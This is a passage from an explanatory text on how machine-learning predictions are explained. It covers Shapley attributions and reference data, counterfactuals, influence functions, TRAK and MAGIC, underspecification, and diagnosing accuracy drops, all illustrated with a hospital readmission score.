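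Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. In their terms, marginal attributions are true to the model and conditional ones are true to the data. They trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years, using four facts about each of 25,535 people, none of which was body mass index. Marginal attributions gave body mass index no credit, but conditional ones gave it some because it is related to inputs such as waist size.

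Two further experiments support their view that each kind has its uses. In the first, Chen and colleagues ranked the inputs of a loan model for each applicant and replaced them with average values, starting at the top of the list. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because the marginal ranking puts first the inputs whose replacement changes the output most. But the result shows that rejected applicants could waste effort by following a conditional ranking, which may include inputs the model ignores.

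The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The model used a few genes from each related group. Conditional attributions spread the credit over the group and found more of the 40 than marginal attributions did. Marginal attributions were about as successful when the model was trained with a different method that spreads weight among related genes. That model took seconds to fit, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours.

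The choice can also affect whether attributions hide or reveal discrimination. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals company whose model recommends every male applicant and no women, regardless of strength. Most of the men are good lifters, and none of the women are. For a man who lifts well, conditional attributions give equal credit to his sex and his lifting, which hides the fact that the model uses only sex. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional attributions can also reveal discrimination, by giving credit to a sensitive characteristic that developers removed but that other inputs still reflect. An auditor might therefore want both kinds of attribution.

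Marginal averages suit the doctor's question better, because the doctor wants to know what produced the score. A conditional average would also have no cases to use, because the patient has a ticked emergency box and a planned arrival, and no training case has both.

### How much the reference data matter in practice

Reference data raise two separate problems. One is choosing the right population, and the other is that software usually takes only a small sample from it.

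*RelShap* maintains that the choice of dataset makes little difference unless the reference data differ substantially from the training data. They do differ substantially for the readmission score, and the emergency tick's contribution changes from 8 to 3. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an explanation. A patient with zeros for both inputs would score 5. Compared with that patient, the admissions contribute 4 and the emergency tick contributes 10.

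A clinical study, *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), changed the share of reference patients who had experienced the event that a neural network was predicting. Raising that share from the real rate of 8.8% to 50% changed both the Shapley values and the ranking of the inputs. When the researchers also balanced the patients whose predictions they explained, new models built from the top-ranked inputs generally predicted better. This supports using balanced data to select inputs, but not to explain one patient's score, since few people want to compare a patient with a population in which half have had the event.

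A small sample can make an explanation unstable even if it is drawn from the right population. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that Shapley values and input rankings for hospital data varied between random samples, though less as the samples grew. The rankings of the most and least important inputs were more stable than those in the middle. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle model, 100 reference cases gave a 95% confidence interval of −36 to 15 for the hour's contribution. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

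Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this changes the explanation a person would read. They explained the same predictions by the same models five times, each time with a new sample of 100 reference cases. On two small datasets, the input most often ranked first for a neural network held that rank in about 96–97% of runs. On a larger credit dataset, it did so in 70.2% of runs, and the top input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A rejected borrower who asked twice could get two different main reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation may come from other random steps in the software.

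Hwang and colleagues also tested a common remedy, replacing the reference data with a few dozen or a hundred typical cases. The explanations then hardly varied between runs, but they often differed from those based on the full data. On the credit dataset, the three leading inputs differed by more than a randomised benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons. They note that condensing the reference data changes the target of the explanation, so the stable results may not apply to the original target. They recommend reporting how much the explanations vary over several runs.

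### What the impossibility results rule out

A positive contribution does not necessarily mean that raising the input would raise the prediction, though people often read it that way. Suppose a model adds 4 points for exactly two earlier admissions and nothing for any other number. Compared with a patient who has had one admission, a patient with two gets a contribution of 4, but a third admission would lower the score by 4. If the model instead added 4 points for two admissions and 8 for three, the contribution would still be 4, but a third admission would raise the score.

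Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average over the reference data.
- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

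SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that moves in a straight line from a baseline to the actual input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that the results of Integrated Gradients can also change qualitatively with the baseline.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only an input's contribution and wants to know which of two ways the model behaves near a particular case, such as whether the output rises or falls with the input. If the model could be any of a rich enough class of functions, no test based on the contribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. Formally, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, where specificity is the worst-case rate of correctly recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity is the same rate for the second. The proof changes the model far from that case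 to give the contribution any desired value, while leaving the model's behaviour nearby unchanged. This requires an input with a continuous range, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for inputs with more than a few distinct values. The theorem does not cover a yes-or-no input such as the emergency box.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to an input, and which way to move that input to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the area around a case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

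These results rule out relying on such attributions alone to tell people what to change, unless one knows more about the model. They do not show that the contributions incorrectly divide the difference from a stated average. They also do not apply to models as simple as the readmission formula. Bilodeau and colleagues say that all the methods recover a linear model exactly, but a single contribution may not be enough to do so. At the new hospital, earlier admissions contribute 0 because the patient has the average number, and nobody could work out from that 0 that each admission adds 2 points.

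*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result. Credit assigned to individual inputs cannot represent very simple functions with a single group of related inputs, but credit assigned to groups can.

One can also test a model's behavior directly by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether small changes in any of ten inputs affect a model's output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the output cannot change too steeply. One run is enough for the emergency box.

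### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. The foil is that output, and no average is involved. To find one, software looks for the input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where y′ is the output the person expected and d measures the size of the change. For "why 19 rather than 9?", the answer is to clear the emergency box.

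The doctor could not have learned this from the attributions. Clearing the box lowers the score by 10 points, from 19 to 9, but the tick contributes only 3 points compared with the new hospital's average, because seven in ten of the reference patients also have a tick. A doctor who subtracted that contribution from the score would wrongly expect 16.

A counterfactual does not show whether a score is unusual. The patient's score of 19 is far above the training average and slightly above the local one, but clearing the box has the same effect in both places. A nurse who wants to know what sets this patient apart from the rest of the ward would learn more from the attributions.

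Counterfactual explanations don't require choosing reference data, but they do require choosing how to measure the distance d between inputs. Suppose that patients who score above 15 get a home visit, and someone asks why this patient is getting one. Clearing the box would lower the score to 9, and removing both earlier admissions would lower it to 15. If d counts the entries changed, the two explanations are equally good, because each changes one entry. If d adds up the amounts changed, clearing the box is the smaller change. A patient might also object that nobody can undo an earlier admission, in which case the software should not offer that change.

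When a model chooses among categories, the foil can be another category. Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, explain why a model preferred one hypothesis h to another, h′, by separating how common the two are from what the input adds:

log [P(h | x) / P(h′ | x)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(x | h) / P(x | h′)]

The last term is the *weight of evidence*. Suppose one patient in five returns to hospital, and a ticked emergency box is three times as common among those who return as among those who don't. For a patient with a tick, the odds of returning rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. On a ward where half the patients return, the same tick raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The evidence is equally strong in both places, so the difference between 43% and 75% comes from the base rate. If software ticked the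 box for everyone, a tick would be equally common among patients who return and those who don't, and its weight of evidence would be zero.

### Explaining models that are hard to query

Most of these methods run the model many times on altered inputs. This is easy with a formula but not with a commercial language model that charges for each request. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rule of Thumb* that SHAP needs 500 extra requests by default to explain one prediction, and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each case, needs 5,000.

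Rawal and colleagues propose using only predictions that the system has already made. Their method learns to estimate the system's outputs from whatever inputs are available, with some inputs randomly hidden during training. An input is important if knowing it should greatly change one's guess about the output. The starting point is the guess one would make knowing nothing about the case, so this method too compares each prediction with what is usual in a set of data.

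In one example, a model gave a 30-year-old a 23.5% probability of diabetes. The person's age raised the prediction according to SHAP but lowered it according to the new method. Both can be right. Changing only the age from the average to 30 might raise this prediction, even if young people get low predictions overall because they tend to have other favourable characteristics.

For predictions about court appeals, the new method's explanations matched the passages that human annotators had marked as important slightly better than SHAP's did, scoring 0.77 against 0.74. Random choices scored 0.47. The explanations therefore look sensible to people, but the language model may have relied on other passages. The method can also give credit to facts that the system never received, so it is closer to being true to the data than true to the model. An outside auditor could use it to learn that patients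 from a certain department usually get high scores, but not whether changing the department would change anyone's score.

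## Tracing a prediction back to training

Comparing the patient with suitable reference cases shows how much the ticked box contributed to the score, but not why a recorded emergency adds 10 points rather than 4. The weight of 10 is a disposition, a way in which the model responds to every patient, and explaining its origin requires going back to training. A question is about such an origin if its answer would be different for a model whose formula, 5 + 2a + 10e, a programmer had typed in by hand. The ticked box would still explain why the score is 19 rather than 9, but the programmer's reasons, instead of past cases, would explain why the weight is 10 rather than 4.

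The weight 10 had the smallest loss on the past cases, but saying so is unhelpful, since something similar is true of every weight in the model. People who ask about training often want to know which past cases mattered, and training-data attribution methods try to identify them.

### Retraining without an example

The direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and compare the two predictions. Researchers call this *leave-one-out retraining*.

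A model even simpler than the readmission formula could give every patient the same score. Suppose it is trained on five past cases, with outcomes of 14, 16, 18, 20 and 27. Training minimizes the average squared error, so the score is the mean, 19. Without the last case the mean would be 17, so that case raised everyone's score by 2 points.

Measuring each training example's influence by removing it and retraining the model takes one training run per example, which is infeasible for a large model. This method can also miss causes that work together. If two hundred similar cases taught the model to give emergencies a high weight, removing any one of them will hardly change the weight, so each will seem unimportant. Removing all two hundred at once would reveal their effect, but someone would first have to suspect that they belonged together.

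### The influence-function approximation

*Influence functions* estimate the result of leaving an example out without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. The idea is to work out how the model's parameters would shift if one example counted very slightly less, and then extrapolate to removing it. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the estimate for the parameters after removing example z as

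θ₋z ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

- θ* stands for the parameters of the trained model, and N for the number of training examples.
- L(z, θ*) is the model's loss on z, and ∇L is its gradient, a list of how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases.
- H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around θ*. H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the curve is steep, the other examples hold the parameters in place, and removing z moves them less.

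The effect on the loss for a new case follows by multiplying this shift by the new case's own gradient:

change in L(z_new) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z_new, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive number means that the loss would rise without z, so z helped the model with the new case. To explain a score instead of an error, one replaces the first gradient with the gradient of the score.

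In the five-case example, the gradient for the last case is 2 × (19 − 27) = −16, the Hessian is 2 and N is 5. The estimated shift is −16 / (2 × 5) = −1.6, compared with a true shift of −2. With a thousand cases instead of five, the estimate would be off by about 0.1%.

For a model with d parameters, the Hessian has d² entries and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. Nobody can do this for a large network, so researchers approximate H⁻¹ as well.

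### How well the estimates match retraining

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, meets this assumption if it includes a penalty on large weights. Bae and colleagues found that the estimates closely matched retraining in that case. Neural networks usually do not meet the assumption, and Basu and others had earlier concluded that influence estimates for deep networks were "fragile".

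Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network to recognise handwritten digits. For each, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the changes they actually observed. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Modified question (PBRF) |
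|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only twenty deletions, the individual figures are imprecise, but the first column contains no evidence that the estimates predict the effects of retraining from scratch.

Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five sources:

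1. Retraining normally starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones.
2. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a "damping" term, which has the effect of penalising any move away from the trained parameters.
3. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Some of the change after retraining then comes from training for longer, not from removing the example.
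4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
5. The software only approximates H⁻¹.

In the networks Bae and colleagues tested, the first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch. They regard these three as differences between the question people thought they were asking and the one they answer with the formula, rather than as errors.

### The question influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues wrote down that other question and named its answer the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

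(1/N) Σ D(F(xᵢ; θ), F(xᵢ; θˢ)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ is the model's current parameters, whether or not training had finished, and F(xᵢ; θ) is the prediction for training case i. D measures the gap between new and old predictions and is zero when they agree. The first term keeps the model's predictions as they were, the second makes the model fit z less well, and the third, with strength λ, keeps the parameters close to their old values.

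Leave-one-out retraining gives the model we would have obtained without z in the training data. The PBRF describes how the current model would change if it fitted z less well but otherwise stayed as similar as possible. The last column of the table shows that influence functions estimate the PBRF much better than they estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

The relevant question depends on who is asking. A technician looking for past cases with wrongly recorded outcomes can use the PBRF, which Bae and colleagues show helps to find mislabelled examples. A hospital that wants to know whether its model would still give emergencies 10 points if it had been trained without one ward's records is asking about retraining, and even a good estimate of the PBRF could mislead it.

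Later researchers have largely accepted the diagnosis. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to language models with the PBRF as its target, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates about groups of examples against it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

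### Datamodels and TRAK

Other methods keep the question about retraining and pay for the answer. To build a *datamodel*, one trains many models on random subsets of the data and records what each predicts for the case of interest. One then fits a score βᵢ for each training example, so that adding up the scores of the examples in a subset approximately gives the prediction of the model trained on it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, write this as choosing the β that minimises

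(1/m) Σ (β · 1_S − f_S)² + λ Σ |βᵢ|

over m subsets S. The symbol 1_S is a list with a 1 for each example in S and a 0 for each one left out, and f_S is the prediction after training on S. The last term pushes the scores of unimportant examples to zero. Datamodels predict the effects of retraining well, but may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

TRAK, Park and colleagues' own method, needs only a handful. It has five steps:

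1. Approximate the network by a function that is linear in its parameters, so that a gradient represents each training example.
2. Compress these gradients, which can have billions of entries, with a random projection that roughly preserves how similar they are to each other.
3. Apply a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients.
4. Average the results over several models trained on random subsets.
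5. Shrink the scores towards zero, which removes the smallest.

To test such methods, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of a training set and trained five models on each. They measured the rank correlation between the models' average outputs and the outputs each method predicted. On one image task and one language task, TRAK did about as well as datamodels and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

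*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations mathematically. The leave-one-out formula adds negligible error, while the linear approximation adds a lot. Even with that error, TRAK can still tell highly influential examples from unimportant ones, but compressing the gradients too far can make it unable to do so. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which leaves out many neural networks.

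### This model or the average model

Park and colleagues average over several models because two training runs on the same data can produce different models if their random seeds differ, and differences due to the seed are not due to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the problem as a sum:

expected squared error = (estimate − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome across seeds

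A better method can reduce the first term but not the second. Methods of this kind can therefore estimate how a new model would behave on average after training on different data, but not how the model in use would have behaved, which is what the doctor is asking about.

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so that the data alone determine the result. Their method, MAGIC, then computes the data's influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training. This calculation produces a *metagradient*, the rate at which a model's output changes with a choice made before training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) had already made this calculation feasible for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

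MAGIC predicts the effect of removing training data far more accurately than earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training images from a standard dataset, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses measured after retraining, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset), the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed as much as 20% of the data. Because the removals were random, these results are weaker evidence of how well MAGIC would predict the effect of deleting a related group, such as every emergency patient from one ward.

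Explaining each prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses the problem of explaining many predictions together. MAGIC also requires a training process in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard processes do not meet this requirement. One workaround is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but MAGIC then cannot account for the examples used before that point.

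MAGIC does not remove the role of chance. It shows how a training example affected a model trained with one random seed, but not why that model differs from one trained with another.

### Attribution in large language models

For language models, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting training data. Two controlled experiments show more precisely where these estimates fail.

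Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first established which training sentences had taught a model a given grammatical pattern. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained them again without the sentences that showed the pattern. One pattern involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. Without those sentences, the largest model's accuracy on the pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked as most influential were among those they had removed.

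The best influence method for each pattern found up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 51% for words such as "anymore", and up to 30% for words such as "himself". For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, it found at most 35%. An ordinary keyword search found 100% for "himself", more than any influence method.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In one experiment on facts, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. These sentences may still be correct results, since removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only three to four percentage points. Models apparently also learn such facts from indirect evidence, in which case no short list of sentences is the full explanation.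 The experiment used a single random seed, so the percentages might differ in another run.

In the other experiment, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that it could have learned them only from known documents. When one document stated each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, it found under 10%. The share found by EK-FAC, a widely used version of influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing.

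Yu and colleagues identified two causes. Standard methods average over all the words in a document, although only a few of them state the fact. These methods also use a loss whose gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. This factor shrinks the contribution of the words the model has learned best, to a hundredth at p = 0.99. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

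They also tested the change of loss on a different set of facts, by deleting documents and retraining the model. Deleting the documents that the original TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 8%, and deleting those that the corrected version ranked highest reduced it by 40%. This is better evidence than a list of plausible-looking documents, because it shows that the model had depended on the deleted ones. However, the test concerns facts learned in fine-tuning, and the methods for tracing a chatbot's answer to its original training data are weaker.

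### Models that test alike and behave differently

Even a perfect account of the training data may not explain why the deployed model behaves as it does, because the same data can lead to several models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently on other cases.

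In a standard model of an epidemic, different parameter values can fit the same early data but predict different peaks. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. We can estimate only this difference from early data. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second.

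To look for the same problem in larger models, D'Amour and colleagues trained each model repeatedly, changing little except the random seed. They confirmed that the resulting models did about equally well on ordinary held-out cases, then gave them *stress tests*, inputs designed to reveal differences in what the models had learned.

| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
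| Recognising objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human judgements: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the real share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Predicting kidney injury from health records | 15 | Accuracy measure: 34.6 to 36.6 | Changed times and fewer blood tests: lower and more varied |

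The kidney model is the closest to the readmission score. It used the records of 703,782 patients to predict kidney injury within the next 48 hours. These records reflect hospital routine as well as health, because staff order most blood tests in the morning and order extra ones for patients who worry them. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. In response, two models that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. Another model, trained without the time of day, did just as well on the ordinary test. The training data therefore allowed the models to rely on the time of day but did not require it.

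The evidence is weaker in some cases. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions varied in accuracy between skin types, but for three of the four types tested, the variation could have been due to chance. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the spread in accuracy was two to five times the spread on ordinary photographs, far less than on some of the distorted photographs.

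Retraining also helps to distinguish underspecification from misleading correlations in the training data. Some skin-cancer models rely on the ink with which doctors mark suspicious spots. If the ink improves predictions in the training data, every well-trained model should use it, and the models will share the fault. If only some of the retrained models have a fault, a model can fit the training data well without it.

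Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) confirm the main finding but qualify the method in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They note that changing the random start does not always produce significantly different models, so getting similar models does not prove that the data allowed only one kind. They instead trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features. In one test, three models gave identical answers to most questions about pictures while relying on different parts of the images.

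Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, performance on data like the training data cannot show which model will do best on different data. They acknowledge that some earlier work suggested otherwise. D'Amour and colleagues say that their experiments underestimate the problem, since developers make many arbitrary choices besides the random seed.

### Two formulas with the same training scores

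The readmission score shows how this affects an explanation. Let m be 1 if a patient arrived by ambulance and 0 otherwise, and suppose that in the training data every patient recorded as an emergency came by ambulance and nobody else did. Now compare the hospital's formula with a twin:

f = 5 + 2a + 10e

g = 5 + 2a + 10m

Since e and m are equal in every past case, f and g give every past patient the same score. They have the same loss, and held-out cases from the same source cannot separate them either. The patient with the false tick has two earlier admissions and did not come by ambulance:

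| Patient | a | e | m | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emergency patient | 2 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Past planned patient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Patient with the false tick | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 9 |

This shows that performance on the training data does not determine how a model behaves in use. A technician who knew every past case, and knew that the model fitted them as well as possible, still could not tell whether this patient would score 19 or 9. To find out, the technician would have to look at the formula the hospital installed or run it on the patient's record.

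The twin gives this patient 9, the score a correct record would have produced, but it would also give 9 to a real emergency patient with the same history who came by taxi. It is therefore not simply the better model.

Training-data attribution cannot explain the choice between the twins. Suppose the model has both inputs, with weight u on the emergency tick and weight v on ambulance arrival. The past cases determine that u + v = 10, but not how the 10 is divided between u and v. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian has no inverse and the original influence formula does not apply.

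Gradient descent, a common training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. Because e and m are always equal in the data, each step changes u and v by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. If u starts at 8 and v at −2, training ends with 10 and 0, which is f. If u starts at −2 and v at 8, training ends with 0 and 10, which is g. Removing any past case and retraining from the same start would not change the difference between u and v, so no past case is responsible for it.

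Training still helps explain the 19. The past cases explain why the two weights add up to 10 rather than 4. The perfect match between emergencies and ambulances explains why testing did not reveal which input the model relied on. The random start, which is also part of training, explains why the hospital got f, although few people will find "the seed happened to be 7" a satisfying explanation.

Often there is a more informative reason. If the developers never gave the model the ambulance data, that decision explains why it relies on the tick. A training method that penalises the squares of the weights would have favoured an equal split, with 5 points for each input and a score of 14 for this patient. If the past cases had included enough planned patients with false ticks, and these patients had returned no more often than other planned patients, the fitting procedure would have favoured g.

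The developers could have found the problem before the model was used on any patient. They only had to notice that the two inputs never differed in the past cases, make up a record in which they did, and check its score.

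## Explaining why a model does worse in use than in testing

The past cases help explain why a recorded emergency adds 10 points. They do not by themselves explain why the formula predicted well in testing but predicts badly on the wards, because the formula is the same in both places. Staff who ask about this are comparing the model's performance in two settings, for example 86% correct predictions in testing and 62% at the new hospital.

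An investigation can go through four steps:

1. Confirm that performance has fallen.
2. Check how people and software record the data.
3. Separate a change in the mix of cases from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcomes.
4. Change the suspected cause and see whether performance changes with it.

The order matters because a problem missed at one step can be mistaken for something else at the next. For instance, software that ticks the wrong box makes it look as if the patients have changed.

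### Confirming that performance has fallen

Measuring accuracy requires the true outcomes, which may come late. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days has to wait 30 days to learn whether a prediction was right. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that teams commonly monitor the inputs instead, but that detecting a change in the inputs does not show how the change affects the model. The rise in the average readmission score is likewise a warning, but it does not prove that the formula predicts worse.

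An apparent fall in accuracy may also be due to chance. With 100 patients, an accuracy of 62% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a fall from 86% is very unlikely to be due to chance. A fall of 3 points, to 83%, would be much harder to confirm, since it takes about 600 patients to reduce the margin to 3 points.

The two figures must also be calculated over the same unit, such as patients or predictions. Sepsis models update their predictions throughout a hospital stay, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many evaluations count each patient only once, for example by using the highest prediction. A hospital that counts every prediction separately may get a different figure for the same model and the same patients. Effective care prompted by a high score can also distort the figures by making a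 correct warning look like an error.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, is a well-known case of a model that did worse in use. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a study by Wong and others that found its performance "substantially worse" than the vendor had claimed. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC (also called the c-statistic) of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 and guessing scores 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations.

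Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But performance varied considerably between institutions, and staff received many alerts, only a low proportion of which were correct.

When sepsis is rare, a model can have a high AUC and still give many false alerts. Suppose 2 patients in 100 develop sepsis, and the model alerts staff to 80% of them and to 10% of everyone else. Of about 11 alerts, fewer than 2 will be for patients with sepsis. In a hospital where sepsis is half as common, the model would do worse if judged by the proportion of correct alerts, which would fall by almost half, but not if judged by AUC, which would stay the same.

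These studies show that performance varies but not why. The hospitals may differ in their patients, records, definition of sepsis or way of counting. The studies of the two versions also used different patients, so it is hard to tell how much better the second version is without running both on the same records.

### Checking how the data are recorded

Leest and colleagues distinguish shifts in the inputs caused by a change in the population from those caused by a fault in the steps that turn raw data into model inputs. Either cause can produce the same shift. For example, if seven in ten records are marked as emergencies, the hospital may be seeing an unusual number of emergencies or using a faulty form.

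The simplest check is to compare the records with an independent source. The hospital could use its booking system or ambulance log to look up how a sample of patients arrived. It could also plot the share of ticked boxes by date. If the share jumped from two in ten to seven in ten on the day the hospital started using the new software, the software is a much more likely cause than a change in the patients.

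People investigating a model with hundreds of inputs need a way to decide which records to check first. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used Shapley values to divide a model's error, instead of its prediction, among its inputs. An input's contribution is positive if it increases the error and negative if it reduces the error. Plotting these contributions over time can show when an input stops reducing the error.

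They tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. Partway through simulated use, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap did not visibly change the model's overall error, but the contribution of the room input changed abruptly. The plots also showed a fault they had not introduced, a temporary corruption of the entries for general anaesthesia. For procedures to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the contribution to the error rose gradually, which suggests a change in the procedures or patients rather than a sudden recording fault.

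The anaesthesia fault is the better evidence, since the researchers did not know about it in advance. However, the method needs true outcomes. A hospital knows on the same day how long an operation took, but must wait weeks to learn who was readmitted.

### The 24-point fall

Suppose again that staff treat scores above some threshold as predictions of a return, but that this time the accuracy for patients with an emergency tick falls as well:

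| | Share with a tick | Accuracy without a tick | Accuracy with a tick | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 20% | 90% | 70% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% |
| New hospital | 70% | 90% | 50% | 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62% |

Overall accuracy has fallen by 24 points. To find out how much of this comes from the changed mix, one can change only the mix and keep the accuracies from testing. That gives 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76%, a fall of 10 points, which leaves 14 for the changed accuracy. But one can equally well change the accuracy first, which gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, a fall of 4 points, and leaves 20 for the mix.

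| Order of calculation | Changed mix | Changed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 10 | 14 |
| Accuracy first | 20 | 4 |
| Shapley average | 15 | 9 |

The order matters because each change makes the other's effect larger. Alone, the change in mix lowers performance by 10 points and the drop in accuracy lowers it by 4. The remaining 10 points are lost only when both change, because the model is then less accurate for a group that has also grown. Either order attributes those 10 points to whichever change comes second, while the Shapley average splits them equally. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it does not follow from the hospital's data.

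The result also depends on how we sort the patients. As before, suppose that one stay in five is an emergency in both places, and that every real emergency has a tick. Of 100 patients at the new hospital, 30 have no tick, 20 are real emergencies and 50 are planned patients with a false tick. The model is right about 35 of the 70 patients with a tick. If it is still right about 70% of the real emergencies, or 14 patients, it must be right about only 21 of the 50 with a false tick. That is 42%, compared with 90% of planned patients in testing. A fall of 48 points for half the patients lowers overall accuracy by 24 points.

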